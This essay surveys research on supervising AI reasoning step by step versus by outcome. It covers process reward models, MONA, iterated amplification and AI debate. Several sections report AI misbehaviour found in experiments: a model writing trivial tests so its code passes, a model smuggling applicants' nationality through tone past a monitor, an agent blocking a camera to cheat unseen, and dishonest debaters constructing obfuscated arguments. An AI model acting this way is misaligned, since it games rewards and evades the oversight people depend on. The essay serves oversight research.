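- The loss is differentiable and depends only on the final answer, averaged over all the scratchpads that the network might write.
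- Each update uses the average gradient over the whole distribution of inputs, or over a sufficiently large polynomial batch.
- Training uses a polynomial learning rate, limits the size of the gradients and is slightly imprecise, either because the weights are rounded or because each gradient includes some noise.

The proof relies on symmetry. The untrained network treats all input positions alike, so the game would be equally hard to learn if the shuffles took effect in a different order. The number of different games that can be made by swapping some neighbouring shuffles and leaving others alone grows exponentially with the number of shuffles, reaching about 2 billion for 64. The answers to these games are almost uncorrelated, so a single gradient can be informative about only a few of them. On average, the network therefore learns about as much as it would from random labels. The scratchpad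 doesn't change this, because the network has no better information about what to write there than about what to answer.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the result is much more general, and that a transformer with an unsupervised scratchpad can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if the task has constant globality degree, meaning one that doesn't grow with the input. This would apply to every task whose inputs are "well-behaved", which rules out, for example, inputs so common that the network could memorise them. The conjecture concerns a different training procedure from the one in the theorem. For each entry in the scratchpad, the procedure tries the alternatives, lets the network complete the scratchpad after each one, and grades each alternative by the resulting final answer. Nobody had proved the conjecture when the paper appeared, and the theorem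 covers only the cup game and the averaged loss.

A real model can fall outside the theorem's assumptions in several ways. If the vectors that mark positions happened to distinguish the bits in the hidden subset, Abbe and colleagues expect a transformer could probably learn a parity that would otherwise be too hard. Causal masking also breaks the symmetry by making the first few tokens easier to use. A pretrained language model is even further from the random starting point the theorem assumes, which is one reason outcome training sometimes succeeds despite the theorem (see "When outcome training finds the steps by itself").

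### What a designed scratchpad adds

When someone designs the scratchpad and trains the model to write the correct entries, the relevant globality degree is that of the hardest single step, given the input and the earlier steps.

For parity, Abbe and colleagues use a running total. Each entry is the parity of the hidden bits so far and depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so the globality degree falls to 2. For the cycle task, the scratchpad lists the points along the path in order. Its globality degree is 3 for any n, because the learner can look at the last point it wrote and the two ends of any one link in the input. The link starts at the right point, and so shows where to go next, with probability about 1 in 2n. Otherwise it reveals little, but even this weak hint is enough to pass the threshold.

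Low globality suggests only that the learner can begin to improve on each step, but a long chain needs every step to be almost perfect. In experiments, GPT-2-style transformers with designed scratchpads did become accurate enough to learn the parity of the first 200 bits out of 400, and they learned the cycle task easily as n grew. Whether they can also solve longer problems than they saw in training is a separate question (see "Training on tasks people can decompose and moving to harder ones").

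The two tasks require very different knowledge from the supervisor. In the cycle task, the supervisor needs only the outline, because once someone thinks of following the links, a few lines of code can produce every step result for every example. In the parity task, the outline is to keep a running total of the hidden bits, which nobody can do without knowing which bits those are, so the outline alone is nearly useless. Being able to name the sub-questions of a superhuman task therefore helps an overseer much more if the task resembles the cycle task than if it resembles the parity task. Many real tasks probably fall somewhere between the two.

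Abbe and colleagues also doubt that supervisors will often have the step results. If people can compute the right scratchpad entries, they could give the model a completed scratchpad instead of training it to write one. An exception is when the entries take a lot of computation but can still be produced for the training data, which Abbe and colleagues see as a "limited middle ground". The training data might also already include explanations, but they think this is uncommon.

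This objection seems too strong as a general claim about step supervision. Language models train on a lot of text in which people explain their working, and a company may be willing to pay experts once for solutions that a model can then imitate many times. The objection is more convincing for superhuman tasks, where by definition no human experts exist.

### Correct steps that follow different methods

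Overseers who collect worked solutions will usually get them from many people, who may use different methods. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi and colleagues study the case where every solution is correct but the methods differ. They assume that a learner could learn the task efficiently from any single source, and that all the sources give the same final answer to every question. Their example is the linear thresholds from the previous section.

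They prove that when the choice of source depends on the question, learning can be as hard as breaking a cipher, even if there are only two sources and the learner knows which one wrote each solution.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden rule labels a number between 0 and 50 as "yes" if it lies between 10 and 20 or between 30 and 40. One source asks whether the number avoids each of the "no" ranges. It writes "yes, yes, yes" for 34 and "yes, no, yes" for 25. The other source asks whether the number falls in each of the "yes" ranges. It writes "no, yes" for 34 and "no, no" for 25. A learner would soon work out the boundaries from either source alone. But suppose the first source explains only the numbers whose answer is yes, and the second explains only those whose answer is no. The learner then sees "yes, yes, yes" next to every yes and "no, no" next to every no. It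 could have written these steps itself from the final answers, so they add no information.

In the real proof, the position of the number depends on the secret key of an encryption scheme, and an efficient learner could break the scheme. The result from Joshi and colleagues therefore depends on an unproven assumption, either that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers or that a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists.

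Even in this case, the learner can train one predictor on each source's solutions and run both on a new question. With high probability, at least one of the two chains will match what the appropriate source would have written, but the learner can't efficiently tell which. If a supervisor can recognise the right chain, she can choose it for the learner. This suggests that step demonstration and step judgement may be more useful together than either is alone.

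Joshi and colleagues also consider unlabeled solutions from several sources, where the source that answers each question is chosen at random. Learning can again be cryptographically hard, though their proof requires the number of sources to grow slowly with the size of the problem. (They conjecture that two would be enough.) A fairly small set of solutions from a single source would make the same task easy, while a far larger unsorted set does not. For this class of tasks, the learner can't efficiently sort the solutions by source either, because if it could, it could also learn the task, so someone who knows where the solutions came from has to sort them.

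Premise 2 should therefore require one consistent decomposition as well as correct steps. Developers already put a lot of effort into this. Joshi and colleagues mention NuminaMath-CoT, whose compilers gathered solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums and rewrote them all in a uniform format. In contrast, MathInstruct combines 13 datasets, and similar questions come with explanations in words in one dataset and with computer programs in another.

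The source of worked solutions can change during training. Joshi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a learner that has plenty of final answers and can request worked solutions in small batches, each from a single source. The learner trains a rough predictor on each batch, with an error of at most 25% on the examples as currently weighted. It then gives more weight to the examples that the predictor got wrong and requests another batch, which can come from a different source. A weighted vote among all the predictors gives the final prediction. Greater accuracy requires more final answers and a few more batches, but not more solutions from each source.

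This is the most encouraging of these results for overseers, because no single expert has to explain very much. But it still requires experts who can do the task. Every solution in every batch has to be correct from beginning to end, and the learner also needs reliable final answers to find where its predictors go wrong.

It is also unclear how often mixed methods cause serious trouble in practice. The hardness results are about the worst case, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that people often criticise such results as a weak guide to practical difficulty. If the learner can predict which source would handle a question, the first of the two problems disappears. This may be common with human specialists, since it is usually obvious which patients a cardiologist would see.

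Parity is a counterexample. A hidden subset of k bits can be added up in k! different orders, and each solution may use a different one. Joshi and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm still finds the subset efficiently, even if some steps are randomly wrong and an adversary chooses the order for each example. Learning from mixed orders does take more examples. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to k, whereas with a fixed order it depends only on the logarithm of the input length. They saw a similar, roughly linear increase when they trained transformers on parity solutions in mixed orders. Learning remains efficient because every solution still reveals something about the same hidden subset.

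The theory is less developed for solutions with missing steps. Joshi and colleagues leave this case as an open problem and suggest a model in which the learner sees only part of each chain. Human explanations often have such gaps because experts tend to leave out steps that have become automatic for them, as the tax adviser did with lines 2 to 6.

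## Judging steps that the model proposes

Judging the model's steps seems to remove the burden in premise 2, since the overseer doesn't have to decompose the task herself. An engineer who couldn't have designed a chip may still notice that two of its wires cross. But the method still requires the model to write some good steps and the overseer to recognise them.

### Learning from people's marks

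People cannot mark every line a model writes, so developers collect marks on a sample of solutions and train a reward model, a second network that predicts the marks. The step-level reward model built by Lightman and colleagues gives each line a probability of being correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten lines at 99% each scores about 0.90, but if one line drops to 30%, the score falls to about 0.27. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

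In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared step and outcome supervision on grade-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which is step demonstration. Another saw five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. There were also two kinds of reward model. One learned from final answers and the other from annotators' marks on the steps of 1,560 solutions. Each language model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them:

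| Training of the language model | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

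Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers, but more of them came from bad reasoning. The last column is approximate because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

The outcome-trained reward model judged steps well. Its scores matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

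Lightman and colleagues collected far more marks on steps, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their labellers knew the final answers but saw no reference solutions. The reward model trained on these marks got 78.2% of 500 held-out problems right when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat majority voting and a reward model trained on outcomes, however many solutions it had to choose from.

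The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test on smaller models. They labelled the same solutions with either step marks or outcome marks, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Step marks gave better results at every dataset size. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from a mark showing that a solution is wrong and much more from one showing where. Lightman and colleagues think the 2022 study found similar final-answer errors with both kinds of marks because it had relatively few step marks.

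These reward models only chose among solutions that another model had written, and that model did not learn from their feedback. The reward model trained on steps often found correct solutions to problems that the other model solved only a few percent of the time, but a reward model cannot choose a correct solution if none has been written.

### Producing the marks automatically

Marking steps by hand takes a lot of time when the material is difficult. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can find mistakes in solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of human labour. Researchers have looked for less laborious methods, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) divides the automatic ones into two groups. Some use a language model to judge the step, and others infer a step's quality from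 the final answers it leads to.

A method of the second kind, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes, has a model continue the solution K times from the step in question:

mark = (continuations that reach the known answer) / K

A step can be scored by the fraction of continuations from it that reach the correct final answer, so it gets 0.75 if six of eight succeed. A cruder version gives the step full marks if any continuation succeeds. Both versions convert outcome supervision into step marks, because they rely on someone knowing the final answer, without anyone having to judge the steps.

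A step's mark also depends on how well the model can continue from it. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that the model often fails to finish a hard problem even from a correct step, which then gets a bad mark. *GenPRM* sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and discarded any problem for which none was correct. The method is therefore least useful on the hardest problems, where overseers especially need help.

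*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey from August, reports that automatic marks can still be worse than those from human annotators or language-model judges. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for training reward models without step marks or known answers. In picking the best of eight solutions, these models were competitive with several trained on human marks. Using them to supply training rewards reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want.

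The step-level reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B achieved a leading score of 78.3 on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. That result is a year old and newer systems may do better, but it shows that a good record on easier mathematics can be badly misleading (see "Training on tasks people can decompose and moving to harder ones"). *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, treats a learned step-level reward model as a proxy and ranks it below running the code or doing the physical experiment.

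### When total scores are enough

If step grades can be derived from outcomes, perhaps nobody needs to collect them. Jia and colleagues proved a result along these lines. Their algorithm takes a record of n attempts, each with H steps and only a total grade. It picks, from N possible rules for grading single steps, the one whose totals best fit the record. It then uses that rule to fill in the missing step grades and trains on them as if they were real.

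The danger is that the filled-in grades may be wrong about a new model, which behaves differently from the model that produced the record. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem limits this error, up to a constant factor, to

|estimated score − true score| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

C measures coverage, which is how well the record covers the new model's behaviour. Each combination of a situation and a step has a ratio, which is how often the new model reaches it divided by how often the recorded model did. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new model takes a certain step in half of its attempts and the recorded model took it in one attempt out of 100, C is at least 50. If the recorded model never took that step, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

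In the worst case, a learner with true step grades also needs an amount of data proportional to C. Outcome supervision is therefore statistically no worse than step supervision, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps, H. Those factors can be large, since the data needed for this guarantee grows with the cube of H.

Totals can reveal the grades of single steps. Some errors don't change any totals, such as overrating the beginning of every attempt and underrating the end by the same amount, but these are harmless. Harmful errors show up in the totals because different attempts pass through the same situation. Suppose that two openings lead to the same position, and the rule overrates the first opening by a point and underrates the second by a point. To get both totals right, it would have to underrate what follows the first opening and overrate what follows the second. But the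 grades after the shared position can't depend on the opening, so some totals will be visibly wrong.

This argument is much weaker for language models. In the usual set-up, the situation is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that the record must then cover whole attempts, which is much more demanding than covering single steps.

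Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each. The recorded model chose at random, and a good model always chooses correctly. If the situation is just the step number, C is 2. If the situation also includes all the earlier choices, C is about a million, because the recorded model made all 20 choices correctly only about once in a million attempts. The same guarantee then requires about half a million times as much data.

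Treating lines with the same meaning as the same situation would group the openings together again. *The Critical Horizon* takes this approach and finds a different problem. The outcome contains less information about earlier steps, and under the paper's assumptions the loss is exponential. In one of its examples, a factory has a 50-stage production line and 10,000 finished items to learn from. If each stage preserves 90% of the signal, the outcomes are informative about stages up to 72 back, so testing the finished items is enough. At 85%, the limit is about 47 stages, and the factory needs at least one inspection partway through the line.

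The theorem from Jia and colleagues also assumes that the record already exists. When a model has to explore for itself, step grades can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with only two steps whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² when the model gets step grades, but exponentially with d when it gets only totals.

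This is consistent with the separations for step demonstration, because Jia and colleagues count examples, ignore computing time, and assume that good behaviour already appears in the data. In the 64-bit parity task, a model that chose its pairs of positions at random would almost never find the hidden subset. The need for a decomposition is therefore replaced by a need for coverage, meaning that the model must produce useful steps often enough for someone to reward them, either because it saw worked solutions before training or through lucky guesses.

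### Valid steps that gain nothing

Suppose that a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and it writes:

1. n² + n = (n + 1)² − (n + 1).
2. Let m = n + 1. The expression is then m² − m.
3. m² − m = (m − 1)² + (m − 1).
4. Since m − 1 = n, the expression is n² + n.

Every line is valid, and anyone who knows school algebra can check it. But after four lines the model is back where it started. A useful first line would have been n² + n = n(n + 1), which is a product of two consecutive whole numbers, one of which must be even.

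Lightman and colleagues' labelling instructions make this distinction. A correct and reasonable line counted as neutral, and only a line that also made progress counted as positive. In an early phase of the project, labellers worked through solutions one step at a time, with the model proposing several options for each step. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. The researchers then had the model write whole solutions in advance.

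Their final scoring method worked best when it counted neutral lines as positive, so it mostly measured validity. This is less of a problem when every candidate is already a complete solution with an answer than when someone is guiding unfinished work.

To measure progress, Jia and colleagues use a standard quantity called the advantage of a step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average final result from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the average final result if the next step is a. The advantage of a step is Q(s, a) − V(s), so a step that doesn't change the average final result has an advantage of zero. Advantages provably work as step rewards, because a model that maximises them also maximises the true final result. Using Q as the reward can produce a worse model.

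In the circular proof, if the model has a 90% chance of eventually finishing, each idle line has a Q of 0.9 and an advantage of zero. A model rewarded with Q at every line therefore gains reward by going in circles, while a model rewarded with advantage does not. The automatic marks described above, which count successful continuations, estimate Q.

Both quantities depend on who will finish the work. The factorisation n(n + 1) doesn't help someone who doesn't notice that one of the factors must be even. On a superhuman task, the overseer may likewise see that a step is valid without knowing what a more capable system could do with it, just as any beginner could have confirmed that AlphaGo's Move 37 was legal without understanding its purpose.

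In subset parity, anyone can check that positions 4 and 9 of an input together have odd parity, but only someone who knows the hidden subset can tell whether that fact is useful. Judging progress on this task therefore requires the same knowledge as demonstrating it, so an overseer who lacks that knowledge gains almost nothing from switching to step judgement. Step judgement probably helps more in mathematics and engineering, because people often have some sense of whether an approach is promising before they can complete it.

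### Approving a step for where it seems to lead

An overseer can judge a step's usefulness after seeing its results or try to predict it beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue for prediction in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They worry mainly about multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns an undeserved reward by combining steps that each look harmless.

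Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step that maximises

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second part with a forecast:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval is her estimate of how much the step will help, made without seeing the consequences. The model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognize. Training gives it no reward for preparing a trick for later unless the preparation itself wins approval.

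Step marks alone don't have this effect. If later rewards still influence earlier steps, the model can learn steps that look good to the overseer and also set up an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in three small environments, where they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests, but got no extra reward for making them thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

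**Reviewing loan applications.** The same type of model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to make a decision. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

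**Pushing boxes past a camera.** A simple program moved around a grid and earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. The game ended if a camera detected a box going in. When the program planned far enough ahead, it blocked the camera with one box and pushed both into the hole. MONA prevented this. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to do the task, but at some planning lengths it still did the task without cheating.

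The loan experiment also shows why the approval should not depend on results. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each application and used its score as the approval. The model in training again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone. Automatic step marks based on successful continuations have the same weakness, so MONA excludes them.

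These environments are far from real superhuman work. Two have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three to make cheating possible. In a fourth environment, where agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training did not produce the stable collusion they expected, so they could not tell whether MONA would have prevented it.

The kind of approval matters for premise 2. In the most cautious version, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves a step only if it would help her, so she needs a complete plan. In a looser version, she predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be right more often. They used it in their main experiments, arguing that evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. The overseer no longer has to write the decomposition, but she has to understand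 each step well enough to see its purpose.

### What foresight costs, and what it cannot prevent

A model trained with MONA won't learn good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. They reply that when nobody understands a plan, people often can't tell whether it is brilliant or only looks good because the reward is wrong. In Go the reward is perfect, so the restriction would only make the model play worse. They recommend MONA for cases where people can trust neither the outcome measure nor their own ability to judge the steps a model takes under ordinary training, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

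A model trained under this restriction can still outperform a human expert by choosing the best next step every time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces a model that scores at least as well as the expert if the approval correctly predicts how well the expert would do from each resulting situation. But an overseer who can't see where a step leads can't make that prediction accurately.

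Approval also doesn't help when a single step fools the overseer. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected output. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. The recommended remedy is to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This makes validity easier to judge, but it can make usefulness harder to judge. An overseer can easily check one line of algebra but may struggle to say what it is for, while the purpose of a whole lemma may be obvious even if its proof is too long to check. Someone also has to decide where to divide the work, which is a small part of the decomposition that judging steps was supposed to avoid.

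In a 2020 essay against myopic training, Richard Ngo argues that a model trained only on single-step rewards may still learn to plan internally, and may use that ability for goals its overseers never approved. Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay and accept that they cannot rule this out. Their method removes one incentive for multi-step cheating, and they think a model is much less likely to find a dangerous strategy by chance than to find one that training rewards.

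An overseer whose foresight is too short could ask a better forecaster, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues use the loan example to show how this could go wrong. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. The overseer would then approve the step she wanted to prevent.

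## Letting AI systems divide the task

Overseers who can't divide a task might ask an AI system to divide it for them. If people could demonstrate or judge the resulting pieces, overseers would have a source of correct steps without knowing a decomposition themselves, and premise 4 would be false. But they would have to decide whether to trust a division they could not have written.

### Dividing as one more task

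The research organisation Ought calls the general idea factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* defines this as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. A program that describes how to do this is called a "recipe".

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for building AI systems this way in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They point out that people often trust work because they understand how it was done, without having seen the results of similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and they knew what each module did.

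Their example is a recipe for finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The researcher first clarifies the question and searches for studies. She then checks whether each study addresses the question, has participants who resemble the person, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a low enough risk of bias. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, she relaxes the question and searches again. People can demonstrate or mark each step, so a developer could train a model on each one separately.

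Someone had to write that recipe, but for tasks without one, Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that the system could divide the work as it goes along. "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all," they write. The overseer would then judge a proposed list of sub-questions the same way she judges an answer to one of them.

Judging the list may be much harder, though, because she has to decide whether the steps together cover the whole task. Someone who reads medical studies would probably notice if the iron recipe included no question about the participants. On an unfamiliar task, she may not notice what is missing, as when the security team checked the servers and routers but forgot the laptops.

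Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect strong pressure against systems of this kind. A developer can start with a meaningful division of the task and then adjust all the parts to improve the whole system's score. The score goes up, but the parts gradually stop doing the jobs they were designed for. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole have already replaced more structured ones.

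### Helping a person with copies of the model

Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, iterated amplification, in their 2018 paper on tasks beyond human scale. The method repeats two stages:

1. **Amplification.** A person gets a question that is too hard for her to answer directly. She divides it, gives the sub-questions to copies of the current model and combines their answers.
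2. **Distillation.** The model learns to give the combined answer by itself, in one go.

The person then uses copies of the improved model to answer harder questions. In the network-security example, she might begin by asking about one router's password, software version and open connections. Once the model can judge a whole router, she can ask about several routers and combine those answers. If every question divides into five, an answer after four rounds depends on 625 small questions, but she never handles more than five at a time.

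The training signal for a hard question comes from answers to easier ones, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. If this method worked on superhuman tasks, it would be an alternative to outcome training. But it requires a person to divide each question she gets, or at least to show the model how. The 2018 experiments did not test whether people can do this, because a short program took the person's place. It divided algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, that the programmer already knew how to divide. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, see the reliance on people to divide tasks as the method's main weakness, since people may be unable to divide superhuman ones.

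In 2021, OpenAI researchers tried a related method on whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each summary against the text it was based on, without reading the novel. The final summaries were mostly sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

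This is an easy case for decomposition, because anyone can cut a book into passages. As in the cycle task, the overseers had the outline from the start and mainly lacked time. Even so, correct summaries of the parts can produce a wrong summary of the whole book. If a clue in chapter 2 seems trivial until chapter 30, a reasonable summary of chapter 2 will leave it out.

### Rewarding a model for good divisions

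In a more recent proposal, a model divides the task instead of a person. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) outlines a way to train a superhuman reasoning model to divide complex tasks into sub-tasks that people can still guide. The paper presents this as a roadmap, not a tested method. According to the project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a decomposer model learns by reinforcement learning to write sub-tasks in a fixed format, keep each one within the abilities of a weaker model, and make the recombined answer correct as often as possible.

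The last of these aims again requires outcome supervision. Someone has to know whether the recombined answer is correct, and this is the only feedback the decomposer gets on its divisions. In subset parity, the weaker model could easily compute the parity of any pair of positions, but the decomposer would still face the same search for the hidden subset as any other learner without step labels. On tasks such as long-range forecasting, there may be no final answer to reward.

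Requiring that a weaker model can do each piece still helps keep the steps small, which ordinary outcome training does not do, but it doesn't guarantee an informative division. A decomposer asked to factorise 8,051 could find the factors itself and then set the single sub-task "Check whether 83 × 97 = 8,051". The weaker model would succeed and the answer would be right, but nobody would have learned how to find the factors. On a question about economic policy, the decomposer could settle the recommendation in advance by setting sub-tasks about exports and none about wages.

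Mai and colleagues rely on what they call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, that if the solutions to the sub-tasks are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too. They call for researchers to measure how far this is true. The MONA experiments in the previous section give some reason to doubt it, since the models learned to cheat by combining steps that looked harmless.

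### A flaw that nobody can find

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system attacks the first one's division of the task. The two systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who won. In the recursive version, one debater divides its claim into sub-claims and the other chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the person to judge.

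*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large software change. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The change's author traces the function through and finds no error. The critic then disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library function, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the system uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check which version is installed and never has to understand the whole change.

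The judge doesn't need to know the right answer either, so debate doesn't depend on outcome supervision the way a rewarded decomposer does. In the original theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can correctly decide any question that a computer could answer with polynomial memory, however long the computation takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

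*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of ambiguous words. The researchers countered this by giving debates a strict structure and letting each side question an opponent's teammate who had not seen the later rounds. They could not counter another tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, even if both know the conclusion is false.

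Barnes and Christiano give a method for constructing one. Suppose that a debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, and otherwise claim 1 is. Nobody in the debate knows whether A is true, so they can't tell which claim is false. The debater then divides both claims in the same way, using other uncertain statements. After seven rounds, she has 128 claims, of which exactly one is false. If each claim is equally likely to be the false one, each looks about 99.2% likely to be true.

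Suppose now that an overseer reads an argument with 100 steps, all of which have to be right. She judges each step 99% likely. If errors in the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

She is nearly sure of every step, but she should think the argument is probably wrong. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, she would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments had this problem too. In their examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the smallest claims to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

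The 37% figure also depends on the steps' errors being independent, which the overseer usually can't check. If exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, then each step is 99% likely to be right but the argument certainly fails. If instead all the steps rely on one set of measurements that has a 1% chance of being faulty, each step is again 99% likely to be right, and so is the whole argument. Perfectly accurate marks on single steps are therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 99% confidence in the conclusion. The bound from Wies and colleagues doesn't narrow this range, because it adds up the steps' error probabilities, and 100 probabilities of 1% add up to 100%.

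Spot checks don't solve the problem, because checking ten of the 100 steps at random finds a single wrong step only 10% of the time. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

For example, the number RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes that nobody has been able to find. The honest debater says the number is not prime and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factorise the number to know reliably which one to attack.

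Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factorisation. The physics arguments worried them more because they saw no similar warning sign in them. An expert might sense that an argument takes an unnatural approach, but that sense comes from solving many similar problems and is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can follow.

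### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but a person can still ask sub-questions that the model can't answer. Suppose she wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asks copies of the model whether each range contains a factor. The right answer is "no" for almost every range, so a model that always answers "no" will seem extremely accurate. She combines the answers, wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and trains the next model to repeat her mistake.

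According to a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post, people can't always tell this kind of division from a good one without working through the entire tree of questions. Having to do that would remove the main advantage of amplification, which is that nobody has to look at the whole tree. The problem is worse if the model divides the task, because the person then has even less idea which sub-questions the model can answer.

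### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is doubly-efficient debate, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. One debater writes out every step of a computation and predicts what a person would say wherever human judgement is needed. The other debater points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs to do only slightly more than T steps of work, even if its opponent does vastly more. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. In the 100-step example, every step is simple enough for the critic to check, so it would check all 100 and show the judge the wrong one.

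But the steps also have to be simple enough for people to judge, and it isn't obvious that every task has such steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, so there should be a version of that work made of steps people can judge, and it should be at most polynomially longer.

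A polynomial increase can still be far too large. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, but a full justification for the rule would be as long as the data itself.

Recursion could shorten the work. Suppose that an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 of its own steps, and that each of these corresponds to 1,000 steps a person could judge, so the full argument has a million such smaller steps. In a recursive debate, the first debater would write out its own 1,000 steps, the critic would choose one, and the first debater would expand only that one, writing 2,000 steps in total. But the critic may not know which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

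A possible remedy is for the critic to test the first debater. In the RSA example, the critic could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the first debater where the factors lie. If the copy can't answer, the debater probably claimed knowledge it didn't have. This works only if the critic can make up realistic problems whose answers it already knows. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example based on cryptographic hash functions where that is infeasible.

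### Betting on the steps

Prover-estimator debate relieves the critic of having to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one AI system, Alice, is the prover and another, Bob, is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely a "yes" answer is to be correct.
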